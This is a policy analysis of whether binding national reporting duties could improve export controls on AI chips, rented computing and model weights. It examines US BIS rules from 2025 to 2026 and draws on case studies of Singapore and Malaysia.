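# Binding national reporting duties for compute and model export controls

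## What states could be asked to report, and what counts as compliance

Export controls are laws that let a government decide who may send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad, and to whom. Governments created most of them to stop the spread of weapons materials. Since October 2022 the United States has also used them to keep advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) out of China, and a few allies have followed with controls on the machines that make such chips. A national reporting duty would require each government to report to other governments, or to an international body, on how it runs export controls on these chips, the large computing facilities built from them, and trained AI models. Governments have had similar duties for decades in arms control, environmental protection and human rights. It is less clear whether a reporting duty does any good when a country lacks the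 means to enforce its own rules and nobody is required to help it.

### One chip's path

Nvidia, the American market leader in AI chips, typically has its chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. American law applies to these chips even if they never enter the United States. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) explains that the United States claims control over foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology. The seller may therefore need an export licence, which is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to grant one. It reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which means it normally refuses them. In January 2026, BIS moved chips such as Nvidia's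 H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, if the applicant meets certain conditions (BIS, 2026).

Suppose the buyer is a trader in Singapore, one of the firms that an industry adviser describes in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* as buying chips and servers there and shipping them on. If the trader sends a server to a data centre in Malaysia, that second journey is a re-export and may need its own American licence. The easier licence review of January 2026 covers only exports from the United States, not re-exports, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* explains that a buyer whose ultimate parent company is in China needs a licence wherever the buyer itself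 is.

Officials can carry out an end-use check after delivery, visiting to see whether the chips are at the stated location and whether the declared customer is using them. The United States carried one out in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across the region, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. American authorities suspect it of smuggling, but the company says its business is lawful.

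Such checks are meant to detect diversion, which is when a controlled item goes to a user, place or use that its licence or the rules do not allow. Singapore's authorities found that three people had lied about where Nvidia servers were going, according to Asia Financial's *China AI Firm Used SE Asia Data Centre to Beat Chip Curbs*. The article also relays a Wall Street Journal story about remote access, in which no chips moved. In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of data on hard drives to train an AI model on several hundred rented servers and bring it home. Data centres could lawfully sell remote access to Chinese firms until an American rule of November 2026 required a licence for large-scale renting.

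### What a government could put in a report

States could first be asked to report the export control laws they have in force. Allen and Goldston sort export controls into four kinds. List-based controls apply to named items, end-user controls to named buyers, end-use controls to unlisted items meant for a forbidden purpose, and services controls to activities such as advising a foreign chip factory. But readers would learn little from a list of laws about how officials apply them. The European Union obliges its members to require licences for listed goods, but a member can still approve every application. A useful report would therefore also give the number of licences granted and refused.

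A reporting form needs separate entries for the chips a country imported, the chips it sent on and the chips installed in its data centres. According to 2025 figures that Head Topics cites, Nvidia booked 22 per cent of its global chip revenue in Singapore, but about 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says most of the rest never crossed the country's border. Singapore would therefore appear to be one of the world's largest holders of AI chips if its report were based on sales invoices instead of customs declarations.

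Even an accurate chip count would not show who rents computing power remotely. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A government would therefore also have to list its large data centres, with their owners and main customers. Model exports are even harder to report. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, stored in files that can be copied abroad without passing through customs, and anyone with a copy has the model. A government could report the licences it issued for weights and the firms that hold them, but it could hardly report copies that left without permission.

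Finally, states would report seizures and prosecutions, which are the most direct evidence that anyone is enforcing the law. A count of zero is ambiguous, though, because it can mean either that there was no smuggling or that nobody looked for it.

Most of this information begins with companies. A company report is a firm's account to a government, such as a monthly list of chips shipped, and a state report is what the government then gives to others. A ministry calculates its national total by adding up what importers and data centres declare. If no law requires them to declare anything, the ministry has nothing to add up, and if they declare falsely, the national total will be wrong. In February 2025, for example, Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies over possible false declarations about server purchases.

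A reporting duty is binding when the text uses words such as "shall", and a government that then misses the deadline has broken the law. If the text only "calls upon" or "invites" governments to report, they can ignore the request without breaking the law. Assistance can also be binding, with some parties obliged to provide money, training, equipment or legal advice, or it can be merely offered, in which case it may never arrive. United Nations Security Council resolution 1540, on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups, requires states to have controls but only requests reports and offers of help. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combines compulsory data reports with funding. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes it as the first treaty whose parties undertook to pay significant sums towards developing countries'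 costs of compliance. The hard case for AI is a treaty that requires states to report but does not oblige anyone to help them.

### Filing, implementation and enforcement

People use "compliance" to mean three different things. Filing means handing in the report. Implementation means having the required laws, agencies and procedures in place. Enforcement means using them to refuse licences, carry out inspections, seize goods and take people to court.

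A country can do any one of these without doing the next. Chayes and Chayes note that a state may count as "in compliance" once it has passed the necessary laws, while a working regulator also needs technical judgement, administrative skill and money. Rich countries also fall short. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability to control such exports were presumably highest.

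The Netherlands and Japan announced controls on chip-making equipment in March 2023, but Japan's took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese buyers stocked up in the meantime. Imports of such equipment into China rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, mostly from those two countries, according to a Financial Times analysis that Allen and Goldston cite. A Dutch or Japanese report filed that April could truthfully have described strong new controls, even though they were not yet in force.

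### What makes an institution weak

Here, a state has weak institutions if it lacks the legal powers, data, staff or independence to enforce a control, regardless of its intentions. Legal powers differ widely even among wealthy US allies. The table summarizes Allen and Goldston's survey as of March 2025.

| Government | Controls on items outside the multilateral lists | Controls on named buyers | Controls on services |
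|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, including for one country only and for foreign-made goods | Broad Entity List | Includes support for advanced chipmaking in China |
| European Union | Cannot impose uniform controls on members | None; uses sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Netherlands | Yes, on grounds of public security | None | As EU |
| Germany | Yes; 20 extra items on its national list | None | As EU |
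| Japan | Yes, under a 1949 act | Buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction |
| South Korea | Potentially, since August 2024; not yet used for advanced chip technology | Buyers under UN sanctions | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Taiwan | Yes, partly specific to China | Own entity list | None |

Laws in Southeast Asia are just as uneven. Singapore and Malaysia have strategic trade laws, Thailand has not finished implementing its framework, and Indonesia relies on scattered customs, trade and sector laws, according to an analysis in The Diplomat that Lebanon24 relayed in Arabic in *قيود أميركية جديدة على رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

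A government that reports it lacks the power to act, though, may be limited by its laws or may prefer not to act. Allied officials told Allen and Goldston that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing laws to impose restrictions that they had previously thought would need new laws. The United States has done much the same. In the mid-2000s the Commerce Department's lawyers concluded that it had no authority over the sale of remote computing, but in November 2026 the department asserted that authority, according to the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

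Indonesia lacks data on its AI chips. CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* reports that after the American rule came out, a researcher in Jakarta urged the government to examine how many AI chips the country imports, which sectors use them and which data centres run them. Fedasiuk says Brazil has less strict rules on disclosing who runs a company, which makes it harder to identify the real customer.

Even the best-funded system can lose staff. In February 2025 the US Justice Department disbanded a unit set up to investigate and prosecute companies for export control violations and other security-related crimes. A month later, the department had not explained who would take over the work.

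Independence is the hardest of the four to observe. An agency lacks it when people above it can stop it from acting against a valued firm or trading partner. In Japan and South Korea, the ministry responsible for trade and industry handles licensing for civilian technology, so an official who refuses a licence answers to a minister with an interest in exports, though this does not prove interference. Allen and Goldston attribute South Korea's reluctance to adopt strict controls to its dependence on exports and its fear of Chinese retaliation.

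### How a report might improve enforcement

Writing a report can make officials review their own work. If the form requires figures on refusals, seizures and installed chips, someone has to request them from customs, the trade ministry and the police, and may discover that nobody keeps them. This works only if the drafters use real records instead of putting a new date on last year's text, and if somebody with power over laws or budgets reads the report.

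Outsiders can also use a report to apply pressure if they can see it, compare it with other countries' reports and check it against an independent source, such as the exporting country's shipping records. They also have to be willing to act. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that transparency matters mainly through the reaction it provokes. Under the Washington naval treaty of the early 1920s, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to those it knew about. They contrast this with oil tankers. Limits on dumping oil at sea had little effect between 1954 and 1978. Compliance became almost perfect after a new agreement required tankers to carry particular equipment, which inspectors could check, and let ports detain ships without the right certificate, which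 cost the operator some $20,000 a day.

A report can also serve as a request for help if the state knows and admits its gaps and someone with money and expertise reads it. But four years after governments signed the ozone treaty, only about half the members had fully met the duty to report their yearly consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. According to Chayes and Chayes, an expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical assistance. The missing reports were themselves a sign that states needed help, so donors who look only at the reports they receive will overlook the states in most need.

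Pressuring governments over gaps in their export controls also conflicts with helping them fix those gaps, because a government that expects to be penalised has a reason to hide them. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*, American officials reviewing chip licences for five countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia, now consider how effective each country's export controls are. That gives those governments a strong reason to overstate their controls.

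### Why states fail to comply

Chayes and Chayes, writing as lawyers, assume that states generally mean to keep their agreements. They concede that neither this assumption nor its opposite can be proved, but defend it as more useful for improving compliance. They attribute most failures to unclear treaty language, limited capacity and the time that large changes take. Capacity matters most when a treaty aims to change private conduct. Any state can refrain from testing a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, but to cut pollution from its power stations it must build and run a domestic regulatory system. Chip controls also target private conduct, so they require a similar system. For missing reports, Chayes and Chayes cite the widely shared explanation that reporting is a low priority at home or that the bureaucracy cannot cope. Their remedy is to clarify the rules, help the state comply and keep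 talking with it.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance rates are high but doubt that this shows treaties change what states do. They compare states to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals but may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. States may likewise choose to sign treaties that require little of them. They want to measure a treaty's depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

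They back this with a model of two states that would each set tariffs of 100 per cent if left alone. Each gains from a mutual cut and gains more, for one round, by cheating. A treaty holds only if the punishment for cheating costs at least as much as the cheating brings in. In symbols, with *T* rounds of punishment and a discount factor δ for the future:

gain from cheating once ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ) × (value of the treaty per round)

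The left side grows faster than the right as the cuts get deeper. With δ at 0.95, two rounds of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, while even permanent punishment cannot sustain one above about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the argument relies only on deeper cuts being harder to sustain. Their historical evidence is more open to dispute, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, and they admit that their measure of depth is crude. Their cases of plain self-interest are more convincing. Governments that broke world trade rules were mostly serving domestic interest groups, and rich fishing nations could have monitored their catches had they wanted to, so technical assistance would not fix either problem.

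If Chayes and Chayes are right, poor states that must report on AI chips without assistance will file late, partially or not at all, and their enforcement will stay weak until someone supplies clear forms, money and training. If Downs and colleagues are right, filing rates could be high everywhere because reporting takes little effort, but enforcement won't improve where the trade in chips or computing is profitable. Assistance would then improve the reports but lead to few extra prosecutions.

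Singapore fits the second account better. It has the laws and the investigators, and says it tracks the chips in its data centres, but its stated policy is not to enforce other countries' export controls. It will still assist American checks and act against firms that break its own laws. Indonesia is harder to judge because it has no dedicated control system and so has never had to show how it would use one. Firms in the region may also have reason to resist. Okun and Viterale point out in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* that China's commerce ministry warned in May 2025 that companies applying American restrictions on Huawei's chips could be breaking Chinese law. The best test would be a country that profits from the trade, files its reports and then receives help. If seizures and prosecutions then rose, that would support Chayes and Chayes, whereas if only the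 quality of the reports rose, that would support their critics.

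## US controls on chips, remote computing and models, 2025–2026

US export controls matter more to Singapore's chip trade than any other foreign controls, and the newest took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it applied at once while BIS took comments. The comment period ran until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule controls chips sent abroad, computing power rented out by foreign data centres, and chips that foreign factories make to Chinese designs. It uses "Super Intelligence" where older rules used "AI", following an executive order on terminology. The rule requires companies to report to BIS but requires no filings from foreign governments, although BIS warns that it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion.

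### The limit on rented computing power

The existing licence requirement for buyers of AI chips with a parent company in China did not clearly cover renting them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips as demand moved to data centres in neighbouring countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

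Under the new rule, anyone sending advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications case by case.

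TPP stands for total processing performance, the American regulatory measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. The formula for one chip is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a model. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion of these operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. A data centre can let Chinese companies use up to 757 H100s before the requirement applies, because 758 would have a combined TPP of 12,000,656, which is over the 12,000,000 limit. National Law Review also gives approximate figures for newer hardware.

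| Product | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 (95 servers of eight chips) |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit is low. The Chinese engineers who took their hard drives to Malaysia in 2025 rented several hundred servers. If each server held eight H100s, they used well over the amount that now needs a licence. The limit also stays fixed, so as chips improve, it will take fewer of them to reach it.

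Only the computing power that the listed companies can use counts towards the total. A data centre with 50,000 chips can stay below the limit if it rents few of them to Chinese firms. Counting its racks would not show whether it complied, so somebody has to check its customer contracts.

Operators cannot get under the limit by dividing the work between sites. BIS adds up "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains are sites that pool their resources, even if they are linked only digitally. BIS also counts access by a customer from another country who trains models for a Chinese company. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, since none would pass the limit or need to know about the others. If the company then networked the chips for a single training run, the sites might count as linked,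 but it is unclear who would report this. BIS deliberately excludes data centres inside the United States, as well as systems that only recommend products or posts to users, provided the exporter reports the arrangement.

### What sellers have to find out

In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller gains little by not asking. Under the new rule, before a server maker ships to a foreign data centre, it should obtain the results of the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. It must be able to give BIS this information. If the data centre refuses or has no answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. The seller must then resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or give up the sale.

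This gives BIS a chain of company reports, from the tenant to the data centre and from the data centre to the seller. BIS has no inspectors with legal powers in Kuala Lumpur or São Paulo, but it can make foreign firms report because they want more chips. The host government is not part of the chain and may never see the reports.

The new rule treats a data centre that is "unable to provide" the information no better than one that refuses. This will most burden honest operators in countries where company ownership is hard to trace. Brazil has looser disclosure rules, so a data centre there could ask every question BIS wants asked and still not know who owns a customer. Brazil's government could fix this with a public register of owners, but the rule provides no money or advice to help create one.

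The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre takes on more Chinese customers and passes the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" that needs a licence, although no hardware has moved. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), anyone who holds or runs the hardware is responsible, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and American companies' foreign data centres are not exempt. Data centres that already supplied the listed companies with a "significant" amount of computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, though lawyers assume it means the same 12,000,000 TPP. Customs officers cannot see a change of customers, so BIS will mostly find out if the operator admits it, an employee reports it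 or the next supplier asks.

### Whether BIS has the power to do this

BIS previously did not control rented computing, reasoning that the provider ships nothing to the user. It also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. WilmerHale says it is now unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule. BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of a split within the government.

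BIS also says that some of these rentals were already illegal. A 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" based in China or another listed country. BIS now says the rule always covered cases where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. It says firms that broke the rule under this reading should disclose it voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable.

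This dispute affects how truthful the company reports will be. A data centre that hands over a complete list of its past customers may be providing evidence of its own offence. Its lawyers will probably advise it to say as little as it can, and governments have the same incentive when they expect penalties for the gaps they admit. A host government that wanted to help would have to pass its own law, because an American regulation gives a Malaysian or Brazilian inspector no power to enter a data centre or demand its customer list. That law might copy an American rule that a court later strikes down.

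### Five countries that need a separate licence

Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence regardless of their intended use, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. BIS weighs the effectiveness of the country's own controls, how well the country coordinates with it on enforcement, and the effect on American security and foreign policy, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

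On paper, the United States treats Singapore more strictly than many countries it already lists as security risks. Applications for Singapore get only a case-by-case review, even though it has a working strategic trade law. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that applications for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which the United States lists on national security and missile-technology grounds, start with a presumption of approval. So do applications for the United Arab Emirates, which received its own favourable rule in July 2026.

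The reference to coordination is the closest thing in the rule to a duty on states. A trade ministry that wants local firms to get chips has a reason to answer BIS's questions, let BIS officials visit and share customs data. But it has no form or deadline to follow, and the criteria, as the law firms describe them, don't specify how much coordination is enough, so a small ministry could spend its effort on the wrong thing.

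Buyers with headquarters in the United States, or with an American ultimate parent, are exempt from this licence if the supplier reports to BIS every month. Suppose an American cloud company receives 2,000 H100s at its data centre in Malaysia in December 2026. By the first business day of January, the supplier must report:

- the parties to the sale and their ultimate parents
- the destination and any additional end users
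- the product, its export classification and its TPP
- the quantity and the date

BIS has posted filing instructions on its website, with a warning that they may change.

These reports should give BIS a good record of deliveries to American-owned data centres in the five countries. It will learn about other buyers from their licence applications. Neither source shows where a chip is six months later, and a supplier that believes a customer's false declaration will pass it on to BIS. The reports go to Washington, so BIS could soon know more about the chips in Indonesia than the Indonesian government does. A host government that wants the same information has to collect it itself. Malaysia plans to do this by making data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

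The Secretary of Commerce can add to the five countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. A&O Shearman's account of this procedure does not mention one for removing a country. BIS could remove a country by amending its regulations, but a government that improved its controls would have no published standard to cite.

Commerce also says it will be "actively monitoring for countries that tolerate evasion". It lists several possible responses:

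- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status for the country in the American export control system
- placing the foreign companies or people involved on the Entity List, which restricts what they can buy, or temporarily banning exports to them

The rule's summary gives no threshold for how much evasion a government may miss before Commerce decides that it tolerates evasion. This matters most for states with weak institutions, because officials in Washington may struggle to distinguish a government that cannot find smugglers from one that does not want to. A state report could help them do so if it gave the number of inspectors, the checks they made and the legal powers they lacked. The threatened penalties give governments the kind of reason to act that Downs and colleagues think matters, though Chayes and Chayes would object that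 penalties do not give a government trained customs officers.

### Earlier designs that gave governments a part

BIS had tried before to get commitments from governments themselves. In 2024 it created a programme that let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Operators had to pass a detailed review, and host countries had to give the United States assurances about the technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024).

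In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which set up worldwide licensing and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy chips freely, while countries under arms embargoes could get almost none. Most other countries each had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States to align its export controls and technology security with American policy.

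Even in this design, companies did the routine reporting, while a government's role was to make promises in exchange for a larger cap for its country. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year (about 1,700 H100s) did not count towards a country's cap. The buyer had to send BIS a certification and report when it had used up this allowance, and BIS wanted notice before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more (a little over 200 H100s), according to the legal news service JD Supra.

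The offer would have appealed to some governments more than others. A country that expected to buy 5,000 chips gained nothing from a cap of 100,000, so Indonesia might have had little reason to sign. Malaysia had a strong reason because it planned large data centres. This difference makes some sense, since the countries with the most chips also have the most to divert. But a smuggler needs only one badly controlled port, and a country with few data centres can still be useful for re-export.

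The offer was never tested, because in May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office in November 2025 to decide whether the press release announcing the change legally counted as a rule. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences for chips meant for companies based in China and the other listed countries, because that requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule. The Diffusion Rule's text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule deleted the tiers and the special authorisation for data centres.

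Between these two rules, on 26 February 2026, BIS sent another, a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House office that reviews regulations, and the office announced on 13 March that BIS had withdrawn it, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) records. The draft would have required assurances from the buyer's government before a large order could go ahead.

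Under the draft, the size of an order, rather than a national total, would have determined when the government became involved. A promise about one known building is easier to check than a promise to improve a whole export control system, and a ministry with few staff could concentrate on a handful of sites. But the draft's assurances applied only to large orders, so smugglers could avoid them by buying small lots through several traders.

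Neither the caps nor the assurances would have amounted to a state report. An assurance is a promise about the future, which a government can give without knowing how many chips it has. To learn whether a government had kept its promise, the United States would have had to get later reports from that government or carry out on-site checks itself. The November 2026 rule drops the assurances and relies on company data and BIS's opinion of each country. Weak governments have less to do under this rule, but they also have no agreed list of problems to fix.

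### Controls on models

The AI Diffusion Rule also created the first American licence requirement for model weights, under the classification number 4E091. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A companion provision extended American jurisdiction to some models that foreign companies trained abroad on American-controlled chips. BIS removed both in November 2026, as Holland & Knight notes. American rules now restrict other countries' models mainly by limiting the computing power available to train them.

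On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

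These events would be hard to record in a national report. An American list of the laws in force would have included the weights control in June 2026, although BIS had said a year earlier that it would not enforce the rule behind it. By December the control would have been off the list. Neither list would have shown that the department had forced two models off the market. A useful reporting form would need to cover orders to individual companies as well as laws and licences, but governments would often want to keep such orders secret.

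Model transfers are also harder to count than chip shipments, because the files bypass customs. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in under 15 minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice that its weights have been taken, in which case its government cannot report the loss.

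If a developer posts a model's weights on a public website, anyone can download them and pass them on. The government could report that the model exists and when it appeared, but it has no list of recipients. This is presumably one reason the 2025 control did not cover published weights.

Many foreign users of a model never receive its weights. Anthropic, for example, keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, so a report that counted only exports of weights could show zero while people in a hundred countries used its models. As with rented chips, the relevant record is the company's customer list. A government could more realistically report the security it requires of companies that hold powerful models and the thefts they have disclosed to it.

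### Bills before Congress

Congress could settle part of the argument about BIS's powers by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control cloud access to chips. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but WilmerHale notes that it had not become law when BIS issued its rule in November. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

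The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include a way to check their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it should not be. This would fill the main gap in the monthly reports, which don't cover chips after delivery, but the duty would again fall on companies.

The MATCH Act deals with foreign governments more directly. It would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they missed it, the United States would extend its own controls to their companies' products. The deadline is a response to the kind of delay that let Chinese buyers stockpile Dutch and Japanese equipment in 2023. American officials would have to judge whether each ally's controls were close enough. The bill is mainly meant to change policy in rich countries with capable ministries,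 so it would reveal little about states that lack the means to enforce controls.

Congress can order American officials to report on other countries' controls, but it cannot make a foreign government file a report. It could make chip sales conditional on such a report, much as the AI Diffusion Rule made larger sales conditional on an agreement.

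## Malaysia: enforcing chip controls without data on importers

Malaysia already has a strong reason to satisfy Washington. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, and its most advanced facilities rely on American chips. On 1 December 2026, twelve days after the new American rule took effect, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament why his officials were struggling to enforce it: "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked Washington for a list of the buyers.

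Malaysia has had a strategic trade law since 2010, with an office that issues permits under it, but it lacks the data on importers that it needs to enforce controls on AI chips.

### The permit rule of July 2025

American pressure on Malaysia began well before the November rule. In March 2025 the then trade minister, Zafrul Abdul Aziz, said Washington wanted Malaysia to make sure that servers reached the right data centres and did "not suddenly move to another ship" (Gao and Hawkins, *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure*). On 14 July 2025 the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) responded with a permit rule. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* mistakenly dates this rule to July 2026.

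MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, some less powerful ones, and the servers that contain them. Nvidia's H100 is well above that threshold. Anyone exporting such chips, or moving them through Malaysia to another country, must tell MITI 30 days ahead if they know or have reason to suspect that the chips are for a "restricted activity", which means work on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealings with people who do such work. If MITI lets the shipment go ahead, the exporter applies for a permit and attaches a re-export licence from the country the chips came from.

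The ministry's press statement of the same day, MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), went further than the directive. It announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of these chips now needed a permit. However, the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) reads the directive as requiring no notice from an exporter who has no reason to suspect a link to weapons. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* calls it an open question whether MITI would look closely at exports to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

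Suppose a trader in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, sells an H100 server to a Shanghai company that runs a shopping chatbot. The trader needs a permit under the press statement, but probably not under the directive unless the buyer also deals with weapons programmes. The sale would break American law without an American licence, but a Malaysian prosecutor has to prove a Malaysian offence, and a defence lawyer would start by arguing that the rule didn't apply. The penalty is up to RM20 million for a company that knowingly breaks the rule and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

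The directive also doesn't cover imports. A company could bring 10,000 chips into Malaysia without telling the permit office, which would learn of them only if someone applied to send them out again. Customs officers receive import declarations, but these generally list AI servers under broad tariff headings that also cover other computers. This probably explains why Malaysia still didn't know who its importers were after having a permit rule for 16 months.

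### What officials could check about Megaspeed

Malaysia's lack of data on importers became embarrassing in November 2026 because of Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of smuggling. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, in The Business Times, cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. YTL Power, which owns the site, called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue".

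On 12 November Johari said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix. He could not "see what law" would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day MITI denied ever clearing Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and said it was working with customs to find out whether the companies had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). By 24 November the police were also investigating.

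Officials could partly check who owned the companies. The company register listed Megaspeed as Speedmatrix's parent. It also showed that MSFusion, another Malaysian company that Washington had blacklisted, now had a single shareholder, based in the Cayman Islands, but not who owned that shareholder. Mida, the government's investment agency, searched its records of data-centre operators and tenants and found that a third blacklisted company, Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary, was neither an operator nor a tenant.

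Exports were harder to check. Johari said on 12 November that some tenants had imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*. Six days later, he said he had not yet seen documents showing this and wanted the shipping manifests, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. But the shipper supplies the cargo description on a manifest. If a smuggler wrote "computer parts", the manifest would not reveal the chips, and without import records officials would have no total to compare it with.

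Remote access would leave no shipping manifest. If Alibaba rented chips in Johor, the chips stayed there, so the July 2025 directive would not apply, because it covers only goods that leave Malaysia or pass through it.

The sellers had better records. In late November Bloomberg reported that a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips was in a Shanghai data centre. It had identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, checked the numbers and found that it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the rack had reached Shanghai. It had obtained export permits and a signed promise not to divert the equipment, according to The Rakyat Post's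 *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

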